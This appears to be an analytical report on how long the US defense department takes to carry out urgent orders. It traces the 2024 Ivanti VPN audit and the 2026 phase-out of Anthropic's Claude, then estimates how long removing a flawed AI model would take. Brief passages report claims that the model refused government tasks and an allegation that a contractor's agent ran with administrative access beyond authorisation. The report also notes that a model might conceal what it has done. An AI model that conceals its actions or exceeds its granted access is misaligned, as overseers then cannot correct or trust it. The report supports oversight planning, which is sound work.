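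Red teams that work all year could measure the delay better. In fiscal 2015, such a team found an important flaw in networks that supported Pacific Command, worked with network staff on a solution, and later confirmed that the flaw was gone. If these teams published the dates they found each flaw and confirmed its fix, outsiders could calculate an upper limit on how long staff took to respond. The figure would still leave out weapons that a red team can't reach over a network, which often take the longest to patch.

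## The 2024 Ivanti orders, followed from issue to compliance

The fullest public account of one urgent order is the DoD OIG's June 2025 audit of how components responded to flaws in remote-access devices from the software company Ivanti. The auditors had the dates on which components complied, but officials redacted them. The unredacted text still lets readers follow the orders down to an organization that kept running its devices after it should have stopped.

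The flaws affected Ivanti Connect Secure and Ivanti Policy Secure. Connect Secure is a virtual private network, or VPN, which lets staff reach an internal network over the internet through an encrypted connection. Policy Secure controls which users and devices may enter each part of the network. An attacker who took over either product could use it to reach the systems behind it.

### Nine orders in seven weeks

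| Date in 2024 | Ivanti | Network defense headquarters | CISA, for civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | Privately warns the customers most likely to be affected | | |
| January 9 | | First cyber tasking order | |
| January 10 | Discloses two flaws publicly | Scans the department's network for the products | |
| January 11 and 12 | | Two more cyber tasking orders | |
| January 19 | | | Emergency directive to mitigate the flaws |
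| January 24 | | Tasking order, "Ivanti Zero Day" | |
| January 30 | | Cyber tasking order | |
| January 31 | Discloses two more flaws and releases its first patch | First fragmentary order | Order to disconnect the products by February 2 |
| February 2 | | Second fragmentary order | |
| February 5 | | Cyber tasking order (contents classified) | |
| February 8 | Discloses a fifth flaw and releases new updates | | |
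| February 9 | | | Order to install the new update by February 12 |
| February 26 | | Third fragmentary order | |

Headquarters issued its first order a day after Ivanti's private warning and a day before the flaws became public. CISA issued its first directive to civilian agencies ten days after that order. The department decided quickly to act, so any delays came after that decision.

Mandiant, a security company, reported that attempts to exploit the flaws rose exponentially after the public disclosure and that attackers learned to automate them. Ivanti had no patch until January 31, so units could only apply its interim protections and look for signs of a break-in.

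By the end of the month, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* warned that some attackers had found ways around the early mitigations, and that others had hidden their traces well enough to make Ivanti's tool for detecting altered files less effective. A unit that had followed every instruction in January could have had an intruder without knowing it. CISA gave civilian agencies about two days to disconnect every affected device. Before reconnecting one, an agency had to reset it to factory settings, rebuild it with a supported version of the software, and replace the passwords, keys and certificates the device had exposed. Agencies also had to assume that attackers had compromised the user accounts associated with the devices.

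On February 8, Ivanti replaced the updates it had released on January 31 and February 1 (CISA 2024). CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* gave civilian agencies that had already put devices back into service until February 12 to install the new update. An agency that rebuilt its devices on February 1 would have had a patch lag of one day, but would have had to update them again less than two weeks later. Ivanti released four patches between January 31 and February 14, so any patch lag for these devices depends on which patch we count to.

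The military orders changed just as fast. Some new orders cancelled or replaced tasks from earlier ones, and by February 26 only four tasks were still in force. An administrator who received the orders late would have had to read several together to work out which tasks still applied.

Officials redacted nearly everything the orders told units to do, but they probably required units to disconnect their VPN devices, as CISA's order did. That would explain why the auditors treated one organization's continued use as a violation and why headquarters later gave it permission to reconnect. Headquarters also issued its first fragmentary order on the same day as CISA's order to disconnect.

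### The five components reviewed

The auditors chose eight of the department's 45 areas of operation and later dropped three, two because they had no affected products and one because the orders did not cover its VPN devices. Of the remaining five, one failed to comply and the other four apparently complied. The auditors' table of device numbers and compliance dates is blank in the public version. It would have been the best public measure of how long the department takes to carry out an urgent order.

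The auditors found that components "generally complied," but they tested compliance with only two of the four tasks still in force on February 26. Headquarters had not asked for evidence on the other two, so the auditors asked officials whether they had completed them, and the officials said yes. The evidence on the devices themselves is better, because the auditors used headquarters' scan records and had staff demonstrate the scanning process, which gave identical results.

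At least one of the areas found signs of a possible break-in and took the devices involved offline. The public version leaves out what CISA officials told the auditors about this.

### How one organization missed its devices

The devices that stayed in use were on a mission network, which supports operations or exercises and is separate from an organization's office network. Officials removed the names of the network, the organization that used it and the area above them.

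The area's staff scanned their networks for affected devices, found none, and told headquarters that the area had none. The area officially sent the orders to the people who ran the mission network only after that, and apparently after headquarters' deadline for finding the devices had passed. Those people managed the network's inventory, so the area had reported having no affected devices before asking the staff most likely to know.

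Scans can miss a device that is switched off, does not respond or has the wrong settings. Headquarters' own scan later found these devices, so scans could reach them at least some of the time. The usual backup for a scan is to check the inventory. Officials on the mission network regularly read headquarters' orders, had learned of the Ivanti ones in January without waiting for official notice, and had already searched their records for Ivanti devices.

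They found nothing because the inventory listed the devices under Juniper Networks, their maker when the organization bought them. The product line had passed to Pulse Secure by 2014, and Ivanti bought Pulse Secure in 2020. The devices were therefore probably at least nine years old, and nobody had updated the maker's name after either change. If a supplier renames an AI model, an inventory search could miss it in the same way.

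The late order may have made little difference, though it looks like the worst failure. If the area had sent it on time, the same officials would probably have searched the same inventory for the same name. An official order might have prompted someone to go and look at the equipment, but the officials who searched in January had taken the orders seriously and still missed the devices. A working scan or a list of the product's former names would more likely have revealed them.

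Headquarters eventually scanned the department's network, found the devices still running and alerted the officials responsible. Officials redacted the date. Headquarters had also scanned for Ivanti products on January 10, but outsiders can't tell whether that scan detected these devices. If it did, headquarters had evidence from the start that the area's report was wrong.

During the audit, the area adopted another way of finding such devices and began sending orders directly to each installation's security manager. The auditors therefore made no recommendation on either point.

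### The exception

After headquarters acted, the organization's administrators asked for an emergency exception to reconnect the devices. The mission network provided something important, but the description of it is redacted. Headquarters approved the exception and then a plan of action and milestones that let the organization use the devices until it could replace them.

Officials said in the plan that they had already reset the devices to factory settings and installed the latest patches. If so, the devices no longer had the known flaws, at least for the moment, but headquarters still expected the organization to get rid of them. The patch lag may therefore have ended well before the organization complied with the orders, and the rest of the delay was the time needed to replace the product.

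The plan also limited when the devices could be connected, but according to headquarters' records, the organization left them connected for longer. Officials explained that they had realized after the approval that people needed more access than expected, so they left the devices connected instead of connecting and disconnecting them as planned. That may have been reasonable for the mission, but they did not update the plan, so headquarters had no occasion to decide whether the extra risk was acceptable.

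Nobody was checking the devices' connections against the plan. Officials at the office that had signed the plan called themselves the "middle man" and said they had assumed headquarters was monitoring the devices. Headquarters had approved the plan and had data showing when the devices were connected, but had no process for comparing the two. The auditors held the signing office responsible as well, because headquarters' online form warned signers that they were accepting the risk.

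The organization had explained how it would protect the devices, and headquarters presumably relied on that explanation when it approved the plan. The protection later lapsed, but the plan remained valid on paper, so an auditor who counted approved plans would have recorded this one as a success.

Headquarters told the auditors in May 2025 that it had to rely on each area's commander or director to oversee such plans. It cited a Cyber Command order of September 13, 2024, more than six months after the last Ivanti order and quite possibly after the exception too. So the two offices may have had no clear written division of the work when they needed it.

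The auditors described what an attacker could have done with the devices but, at least publicly, reported no evidence that anyone had broken into this network. Mandiant had seen attackers use the flaws on networks outside the department to bypass multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, then steal data and leave themselves a way back in.

### Complaints about the orders

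Several areas told the auditors that the tasking order and its follow-ups were hard to act on immediately, again partly because of the names. Headquarters used the names of two Ivanti products interchangeably and contradicted itself about whether the orders covered certain devices. The first fragmentary order used a different term from the tasking order it amended. Ivanti Pulse Secure is the software component of Connect Secure, and Ivanti also calls it Secure Access Client. An administrator reading quickly could easily have taken these names for separate products.

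Areas had to ask headquarters what it meant before they could start. Headquarters explained its intent verbally but never formally included it in the tasking order or any of the three fragmentary orders. Anyone who missed the explanation or joined later had only the contradictory text.

The cyber tasking orders also contained lists for staff to load into their security tools, including malicious internet addresses to block and patterns for recognizing the attackers' software. Headquarters often sent these lists as PDF files, which security tools cannot easily read, so staff typed in the entries by hand. This took time and could introduce errors. One wrong digit in an address could leave the attacker's server unblocked and block a harmless one.

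Headquarters sent the tasking order and fragmentary orders over SIPRNet, the department's more secure network, although they contained no classified information. Some subordinate units lacked ready access to SIPRNet, so area staff had to move each order to the unclassified network before passing it on. This delayed the emergency response on devices that anyone on the internet could attack.

None of the areas appears to have told the auditors how many hours or days of delay these problems caused. A day spent moving files would matter little under an order that allows three weeks, but it would use up half of a limit like the two days that CISA gave civilian agencies.

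### Headquarters' replies and the recommendations

The inspector general made four recommendations, one to the department's chief information officer and three to headquarters. Headquarters agreed with its three, but explained in its May 8, 2025 reply why the problems would be hard to fix.

The auditors wanted each order to list a product's current, former and alternate names as far as possible. Headquarters answered that it tried to include all relevant information while sending orders quickly, and that new tools would help. The inspector general considered this only a partial answer, because headquarters is in contact with the vendor during an emergency and is best placed to ask for the names. This seems right, since asking Ivanti for its products' former names would have taken a few minutes, and headquarters could have included them in any of the later orders.

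Headquarters said it had too few tools and people to monitor every plan, but the auditors had found that it had the data to monitor this one. Both may be true, since checking one VPN's connection records is much easier than checking every approved plan in the department. Headquarters also said that its main way of holding an area to account was to disconnect the offending network, a step it "seldom used" because of the harm to the missions that depended on that network. The threat is therefore weakest against the networks that commanders most need. A milder penalty might work better against a unit that breaks the conditions of a plan.

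Money was another obstacle because headquarters does not pay for most of what it orders. An area told to remove a vulnerable product has to fund the replacement itself. Civilian agencies could get Ivanti's software upgrade free, but a unit that has to buy another company's equipment may have to wait for its budget. This may partly explain why the organization took time to replace its VPN devices, although the auditors did not say so.

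Headquarters defended its use of SIPRNet, saying that a single channel saved areas from having to watch three networks for orders: NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS, the network for Top Secret information. But an area's staff must then copy the orders for subordinate units that cannot read SIPRNet. Headquarters was seeking people and money to issue orders on all three networks.

When the inspector general published the audit on June 4, 2025, all four recommendations were open. Two of them, on product names and on keeping inventories up to date, were also unresolved, meaning officials had not yet proposed enough to satisfy the auditors. The chief information officer's reply on inventories arrived too late for the auditors to include it. Headquarters had promised to monitor plans better once it became a higher-level command, which it did in May 2025.

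No later status for the four recommendations seems to be public. The DoD OIG's page for the audit gives only the objective and background. The DoW OIG's June 2026 summary had few recommendations still open. If it included the Ivanti audit, officials had probably closed at least two of the four by then, but that would not show whether anyone now checks the conditions of approved plans.

The audit also raised concerns about how the National Information Assurance Partnership evaluates and certifies commercial products of this kind. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported these concerns to the NSA's cybersecurity director in a September 2025 advisory, *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process*.

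### Evidence on the length of the delay

The public version of the audit supports only a rough minimum estimate of how long the organization took to stop using the devices. The inspector general announced the audit on March 11, 2024. While the auditors were choosing which areas to review, headquarters told them that some users were still running their Ivanti VPNs. If that was true on or after March 11, the devices were still in service at least 47 days after the January 24 tasking order. The organization could have taken much longer, and an approved exception covered some of that time.

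One of the five audited areas failed, but the failure rate across the department could be higher or lower than 20 percent. The auditors deliberately included areas that headquarters had identified as still using the devices, which makes the rate look too high. But they considered only areas that had reported the products or that headquarters knew about from scans or other sources. The audit therefore could not have found a device that both the area and headquarters had missed, which makes the rate look too low.

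The case shows how an urgent order can fail, but one case can't establish how often such failures happen or how many days they usually add. The failures were ordinary, and the audits of the finance agency and of the Air Force's control systems found similar ones, so it is reasonable to expect them in other urgent orders.

A second order traced in this much detail would be a useful comparison. In September 2022 the inspector general published an audit of the department's response to the compromise of SolarWinds Orion, a widely used network-management product. The Ivanti audit summarizes the results of that earlier audit, but officials redacted all but the first sentence of the summary.

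## Replacing a whole product, from Windows 10 to AI models

A unit that replaces a product instead of patching it, as the organization with the Ivanti devices had to, may also need to rework whatever people built around it. Retiring an AI model is closer to replacing a product, and the department spent much of 2026 retiring Claude, Anthropic's model.

### The move to Windows 10

The department's best-known product change is its move to Windows 10. In February 2016 Defense Secretary Ash Carter ordered components to upgrade their machines, about 4 million by Microsoft's count, by the end of January 2017. Components missed the deadline, which officials extended, and some were still upgrading in 2018, so the move took about twice as long as Carter had allowed, or longer. Some computers were too old for the new version's security features, and units had to test, rebuild or give up programs written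 for earlier versions.

Replacing an AI model on a few servers avoids the hardware problem on office computers, but people still have to update the programs they wrote for the old version.

### AI models on the department's networks

In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model running on the department's classified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, while Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available on unclassified ones. That month xAI, which makes Grok, became the second company approved for classified use, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). But in March, CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* still described Anthropic as the only company with models deployed on classified systems.

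By September the department had ChatGPT and Grok running in Maven Smart System, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Maven is an intelligence analysis and targeting platform that Palantir operates. Both models had also recently been added to GenAI.mil, the department's AI service for unclassified work. Reports usually name the companies but not the exact model versions, so outsiders can't easily tell how current the models are.

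Court records describe how a new version gets onto these networks. The department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic only supplied the model, either to the department or to a main contractor. Each new version was a newly trained model that completely replaced the old one, so it could not be updated like ordinary software. Before each replacement, cloud providers and the department ran security tests and their own evaluations. They gave the model prompts resembling real tasks and compared its answers with a baseline and with human answers.

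It was also undisputed in that case that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and could not change or shut down a model it had delivered. A company that found a dangerous flaw in a model supplied this way could warn the department, but someone at the department or a contractor would have to turn the model off.

A second court, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), put more weight on Anthropic's influence. It noted that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The two courts' descriptions are compatible if the updates are new versions that the department would test before use.

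Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 reportedly set a goal of fielding new models within 30 days of their public release. There seems to be no public list of release and fielding dates to show whether the department meets it. The goal is more plausible for a new version from a company already on the network than for a model from a company new to it. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), from the technology site Tech Times, reports that in early June, more than three months after xAI got its approval, the department was still testing models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements for Claude across classified systems.

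Models may be easier to replace in GenAI.mil than in Maven. An official complained to Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no API, the connection that lets other programs call a model, so staff could not link it to their inboxes or build agents with it. The lack of an API makes the service less useful, but it also means few other programs break when the model changes. This may not last, because the department's AI office was already training sailors to build agents in July.

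### The order to remove Claude

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude could not yet carry out reliably. Department officials argued that a supplier should not limit lawful military use. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies like the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the same deadline and said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude it from sensitive systems.

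The government did not treat the model as an emergency. It argued that it could not trust the company, but conceded in the California case that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hidden from users. The phase-out is therefore better evidence of how long a planned replacement takes than of how fast the department would react to a misbehaving model.

Six months from the announcement would have been August 27, but the deadline moved twice. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave components 180 days in a memo that news organizations date to March 6 and the court to March 5. She then issued a nearly identical memo on April 2, which restarted the 180 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

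The department told the BBC on October 5 that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. How late that was depends on which order we count from.

| Start of the count | Time allowed | Deadline | Days from the start to October 5 | Days late on October 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
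| Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | Six months | August 27 | 220 | 39 |
| First memo, March 6 | 180 days | September 2 | 213 | 33 |
| Second memo, April 2 | 180 days | September 29 | 186 | 6 |

The department may have stopped using Claude some days before the announcement. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using it the previous week, which included the September 29 deadline. The department may therefore have met its last deadline exactly, about a month after the first one passed.

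### Civilian agencies that switched off at once

Civilian agencies disabled Claude much faster. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI service for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's order. The government's personnel office blocked access that day. The Department of Veterans Affairs followed on March 3, and by the end of that week the Treasury had no Anthropic models available. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to stop all staff from using the company's tools.

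These agencies took between a few hours and about a week to disable the model, but they had not necessarily replaced it by then. On March 2 the health department was already planning to disable Claude when it told employees to identify what depended on it and look for alternatives. The court order does not record how much work stopped in the meantime.

Many civilian employees probably used Claude through a website or a shared service, which an administrator can shut off centrally. The Defense Department had built it into intelligence software and was using it in operations against Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked the day after the order. The difference in speed therefore reflects both how hard Claude was to remove and how much each agency stood to lose by removing it.

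### Passing the order down

The 180 days included the time each level of command took to write its own order. The Air Force issued its instruction on May 21, seven weeks after Davies' second memo. The instruction was less than a page long, and the service gave no reason for the delay. The Air Force Research Laboratory notified its contractors another seven weeks later, on July 9, when 98 of the 180 days had passed.

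The laboratory asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1, to leave time for paperwork before the department's deadline. A contractor that first heard of the order in July had 23 days to find the products and 54 to remove them. But the laboratory's notice suggests that some contractors had heard earlier, and Hegseth had announced the ban publicly in February.

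Other organizations passed the order on sooner. In April, General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) told the defense company's suppliers to review the memo and their orders from the company. Ten companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures stopped using Claude for defense work within days of the announcement, the firm's managing partner told CNBC, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They were still replacing it with other services, so they too had stopped using it before they had a substitute.

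The companies also had to work out where they were using Claude. According to Breaking Defense, software firms often subcontract to one another, which can hide Anthropic's models inside another company's product. Unlike the mislabeled Ivanti devices, a model hidden this way may leave nothing on the user's network for a scan to detect. The department relied on contractors to report their own use through an online form, and the accuracy of those reports is unknown.

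The first version of the ban was also too broad to carry out as written. Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the department later limited the ban to work on defense contracts. A contractor that started removing Claude from its whole business in February would have done more than it needed to.

### Rebuilding what people had made with it

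Users and contractors told Reuters in March that Claude would be difficult to replace (Military Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026). Maven contained many prompts and automated workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A person familiar with the system said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Developers elsewhere in the department expected to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

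These parts need work because a prompt that gets a reliable answer from one model may get a worse answer from another, or one in a different format. For example, a program that expects a list of locations in a certain order could fail if the new model adds an explanation before the list. Engineers have to run each workflow with the new model, compare the results with the old model's, and rewrite the prompts where the results differ. A hundred workflows would take roughly ten times as much work as ten.

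The new combination also needs approval. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems built on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months if a new system replaced an existing one. The department reported finishing in about seven months, so either his estimate was too high for most of the systems or officials shortened the process. His estimate may not apply to Maven, which stayed in place while the model inside it changed.

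In the meantime, an official told Reuters, staff were doing some tasks by hand in programs such as Excel, including searches of large datasets that Claude had handled. If staff can fall back on a slower method, a unit can disable a model before its replacement is ready. Working by hand would be harder for an analyst facing hundreds of targets a day. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day.

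Many users also did not want to switch. Contractors said Claude was better than the alternatives, and one said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. These staff had reason to think the order might not last. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, emailed the company's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

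The seven months therefore include some deliberate delay as well as technical work, and we can't separate the two using public evidence. If the order had been about a model that was deceiving its users, staff would probably have been less eager to keep it, but they would still have had to rebuild the same workflows.

Anthropic does not appear to have slowed the removal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered during the negotiations to help move the department to another supplier, and he did so again publicly when talks failed. Hegseth and Trump demanded that the company keep providing its services during the phase-out. Replacement could be harder if the old supplier refused to help or had gone out of business.

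### What the department had moved, and when

Only a few public statements describe progress between the order and its completion. On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By that estimate, the change would start no earlier than mid-April, about seven weeks after Hegseth's announcement.

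On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the move was complete and that the department had moved all the Maven and other Palantir work "months ago". If "months" means at least two, Maven had changed models by about July 10, within about four and a half months of the announcement. If Stanley's estimate also covered Maven, the switch can't have begun before mid-April, so it took less than three months.

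Michael did not define the 90 percent. He could have been counting systems, users or work, and the remaining tenth may have been the hardest to move. By then 195 days had passed since the announcement, and moving the rest took up to 25 more. The last uses of Claude seem to have ended faster than the finance agency patched its last machines in 2011, perhaps because fewer remained and senior officials were watching.

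People who spoke to the BBC gave a somewhat different account, saying the department had used Claude until the week before the October announcement for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, including through Maven. They did not clearly say that Maven was still using it that week, so the late use may have been elsewhere and Michael may have been right about Maven. If Maven was still using Claude, the department had moved less than he claimed. No independent check is public, and the only completion date comes from the department.

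Michael said the change had "been great". He reported that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. This is his summary of users' opinions, and he had an interest in the move succeeding. He also said the department had made a mistake by depending on a single model, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. If a network already had several approved models, the department could skip some of the approval work next time, but engineers would still have to test each workflow.

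Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the length of the phase-out showed that these tools are not "just plug and play". Her explanation fits the reports from March, but the department also gave itself six months and then extended the deadline. Organizations often use the time they have, so a shorter deadline might have produced a shorter phase-out.

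### Exemptions and court rulings

Davies allowed exemptions from the start. Components could ask to keep using Claude after the deadline for "mission-critical" national security work if they had no workable alternative. Only she could approve these requests, and the component had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, similar to a plan of action and milestones. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) described the exemptions as reserved for rare and extraordinary circumstances.

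The number of exemptions is not public. Exemptions would affect the completion date, since the department could declare the phase-out finished while some approved use continued. Michael's wording in November allowed for this. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted account of his CNBC interview, he was asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He ruled out war activities, supply chain activities and the uses that Anthropic refused to support, but did not say that all use had stopped.

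Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, may explain part of this. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying it around April. In May, Michael described Mythos as a separate national security matter that the whole government was handling. So one part of the department was apparently installing a new Anthropic model while others were removing the older ones.

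The courts never required the department to keep Claude. On March 26 the California court temporarily blocked the directives and Hegseth's designation, but expressly left the department free to move to other suppliers by lawful means. Davies' second memo came a week later and no longer described Anthropic as an unacceptable supply chain risk. The ruling probably prompted this change, although the Pentagon did not answer questions from Breaking Defense. If so, the case delayed the deadline by 27 days, from September 2 to September 29.

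The same court ruled for Anthropic on August 27, when the original six months would have ended, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. It again said that the department could choose its own suppliers. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Only four days then remained before the last deadline, so this ruling can have done little to speed up the work.

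The lawsuits probably had more effect on planning. In March, officials and contractors were deciding whether to switch fully to another company or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. Keeping the old prompts and workflows ready takes extra effort, but it would save much more effort if the ban ended. The case was still unresolved in late 2026. On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear it (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*), and on November 18 the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

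## How long it could take to replace a flawed AI model

The department took about seven months to remove Claude, but it was changing suppliers and kept using the model in the meantime. There is no public case of the department withdrawing a model because it was behaving dangerously. Any estimate of how long that would take has to combine the Claude case with the patching record, and there is no evidence of how long some of the work would take.

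### From the first sign of trouble to a working substitute

The work divides into nine steps. Disabling a model takes six of them, and replacing it takes all nine.

| Step | Needed to disable? | Closest evidence | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | Yes | None for a model in military use | Unknown |
| Decide what to do | Yes | First Ivanti order came a day after the private warning | Days in an emergency |
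| Issue the order and pass it down | Yes | Air Force took seven weeks to pass on the second Claude memo | One day to several weeks |
| Find every copy | Yes | Ivanti devices sat in an inventory under the name Juniper | Days to months, with no upper limit |
| Obtain a substitute | No | Several companies' models were on the networks by September 2026 | No time if one of them will do, otherwise months |
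| Move it onto the network | No | A 4-gigabyte file takes nine hours at 1 megabit per second | Hours to days |
| Test and approve it | No | 30-day fielding goal; contractors' estimates of up to 18 months | One to 18 months |
| Switch off the old model or install the new one | Yes | Half the finance agency's overdue flaws were still open after ten weeks | Minutes on one server, months across many sites |
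| Verify the result | Yes | Monthly scans; nobody checked the Ivanti plan | Up to a month, if anyone checks |

Adding up the last column would overestimate the total time, because some of the work can overlap. Engineers can test a substitute while administrators are still looking for copies of the old model. Finding the copies is probably the slowest part of disabling a model, and testing and approval are probably the slowest part of replacing one.

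The closest public example of the department dealing with a model's bad behavior comes from the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic. The court cited occasions when the model had supposedly refused government tasks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and Anthropic later resolved those problems. Users notice a refusal immediately, but they may not notice when a model conceals what it has done, and testers may need many attempts to reproduce rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

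Officials could disable the model on suspicion and confirm the flaw afterward. That would be an easy choice if the model drafts emails, but much harder if analysts are using it in a war.

Headquarters could prepare for some of these steps before an emergency. According to the DoD OIG, it used information from CISA and the National Security Agency to write a playbook for the Ivanti flaws, with instructions for resetting devices, installing patches and looking for signs of a break-in. A playbook for AI models could explain how to stop the server program, which files to delete and how to check what an agent had changed.

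### Lists of deployed models

In April 2021 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Defense Department's AI office, gave Congress a first inventory of the department's AI work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) described it as a list of 685 projects and budget lines. The center left out classified work and anything the department paid for from its operating funds, because it didn't yet have all those budget documents in machine-readable form. Officials could not estimate how much was missing. The department's budget rules also exempted many AI projects inside weapon systems from reporting.

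The center told Congress that AI is hard to track because it is usually part of another system. GAO surveyed 39 organizations across the department and found that they had no consistent definition of AI or method of tracking it.

Even a complete version of that inventory would not help much with a removal order, because it was designed to track projects and money. To carry out the order, an administrator needs to know which model and version is running, which servers it runs on, and which applications depend on it.

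GAO closed its recommendation for a full inventory plan after the department gave the White House budget office a roadmap with tasks and dates, though the inventory itself may not have been finished. GAO kept open a separate recommendation to define who is responsible for what in the department's AI work, because the AI office had not published the necessary directive by August 2025. If those responsibilities are still undefined, an order to remove a model could run into the same confusion as at the seven command-and-control sites.

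Congress has since required a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department currently uses, according to a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold on the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* gives 2028 as the deadline for the department to assess its major AI systems. Officials can't assess models they don't know about, so this work should produce a list of at least the major ones.

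A House amendment from June 2026 would go further. Its text (House Rules Committee, 2026) describes an AI "bill of materials" covering base models, versions fine-tuned for the department, models trained internally, and any other version in use, along with each one's settings and the context in which it runs. This is close to what an administrator would need to replace a flawed model. Lawmakers would have had less reason to propose it if the department already kept such a list, and there is no public sign that it does.

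Neither kind of list would include a model that someone connected without permission. In October 2026, WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had linked a personal Claude Code account to a Pentagon system on NIPRNet, and that the agent ran there for about two months. It reportedly had administrative access and could deploy software and create cloud servers. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit.

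If the allegation is true, a search for model files would have found nothing because the weights stayed with Anthropic. Investigators would have had to look for the agent's network traffic or its activity on the system. Some users also have a strong reason to prefer outside tools. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems.

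### A formula for the copies that remain

Suppose the department has found the copies and ordered units to remove them. If each remaining copy has the same chance of removal in any given week, the number left falls by half over each equal period. The length of that period is the half-life, h. The share of copies left after time t is:

S(t) = 2^(-t/h)

The finance agency's scans give a half-life of about two months. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Are Needed to the Defense Finance and Accounting Service* (2012) reported that 507 of 1,007 overdue flaws were still open after about ten weeks, which gives a half-life of 71 days. Counting machines is a closer comparison, because a copy of a model is more like a machine than a single flaw. In October, 199 of the 430 affected machines still had an August flaw, which gives a half-life of 63 days.

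With a half-life of two months, 25 percent of the copies remain after four months and 12.5 percent after six.

The last copy takes much longer than a typical one. On average each copy takes h / ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69, so about 2.9 months. With ten copies left, any of ten could go next, so the first removal comes after about a tenth of that time, or nine days. The next comes after a ninth of 2.9 months, and so on, until the last copy takes the full 2.9 months by itself. Adding up these waits gives the expected time to remove all N copies:

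T(N) = (h / ln 2) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N)

At this pace, removing every copy would take about 8.5 months for 10 copies and 15 months for 100. Ten times as many copies take less than twice as long to remove, because most of the time is spent on the last few. But a deadline is much harder to meet with more copies. The chance of removing all 10 within six months is about one in four, and the chance of removing all 100 is close to zero.

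### Changing the assumptions

The two-month figure rests on two scans of one accounting network in 2011. Other organizations that auditors scanned twice would give very different half-lives.

| Organization | Flaws or machines still affected | Half-life, months | Last of 10 copies, months | Last of 100 copies, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor B, unclassified network | 1% after about a month | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
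| DISA | Just over 10% after two months | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Contractor E, classified workstations | 36% after about three months | 2.0 | 8.6 | 15 |
| Finance agency, by machine | 46% after about ten weeks | 2.1 | 8.7 | 15 |
| Contractor G, unclassified network | 88% after about a month | 5.2 | 22 | 39 |

The finance agency's figure may match Contractor E's by coincidence. The agency's list contained only overdue flaws, so the half-life calculated from it is probably too long for all copies of a model, though it may be about right for the copies that remain after a deadline.

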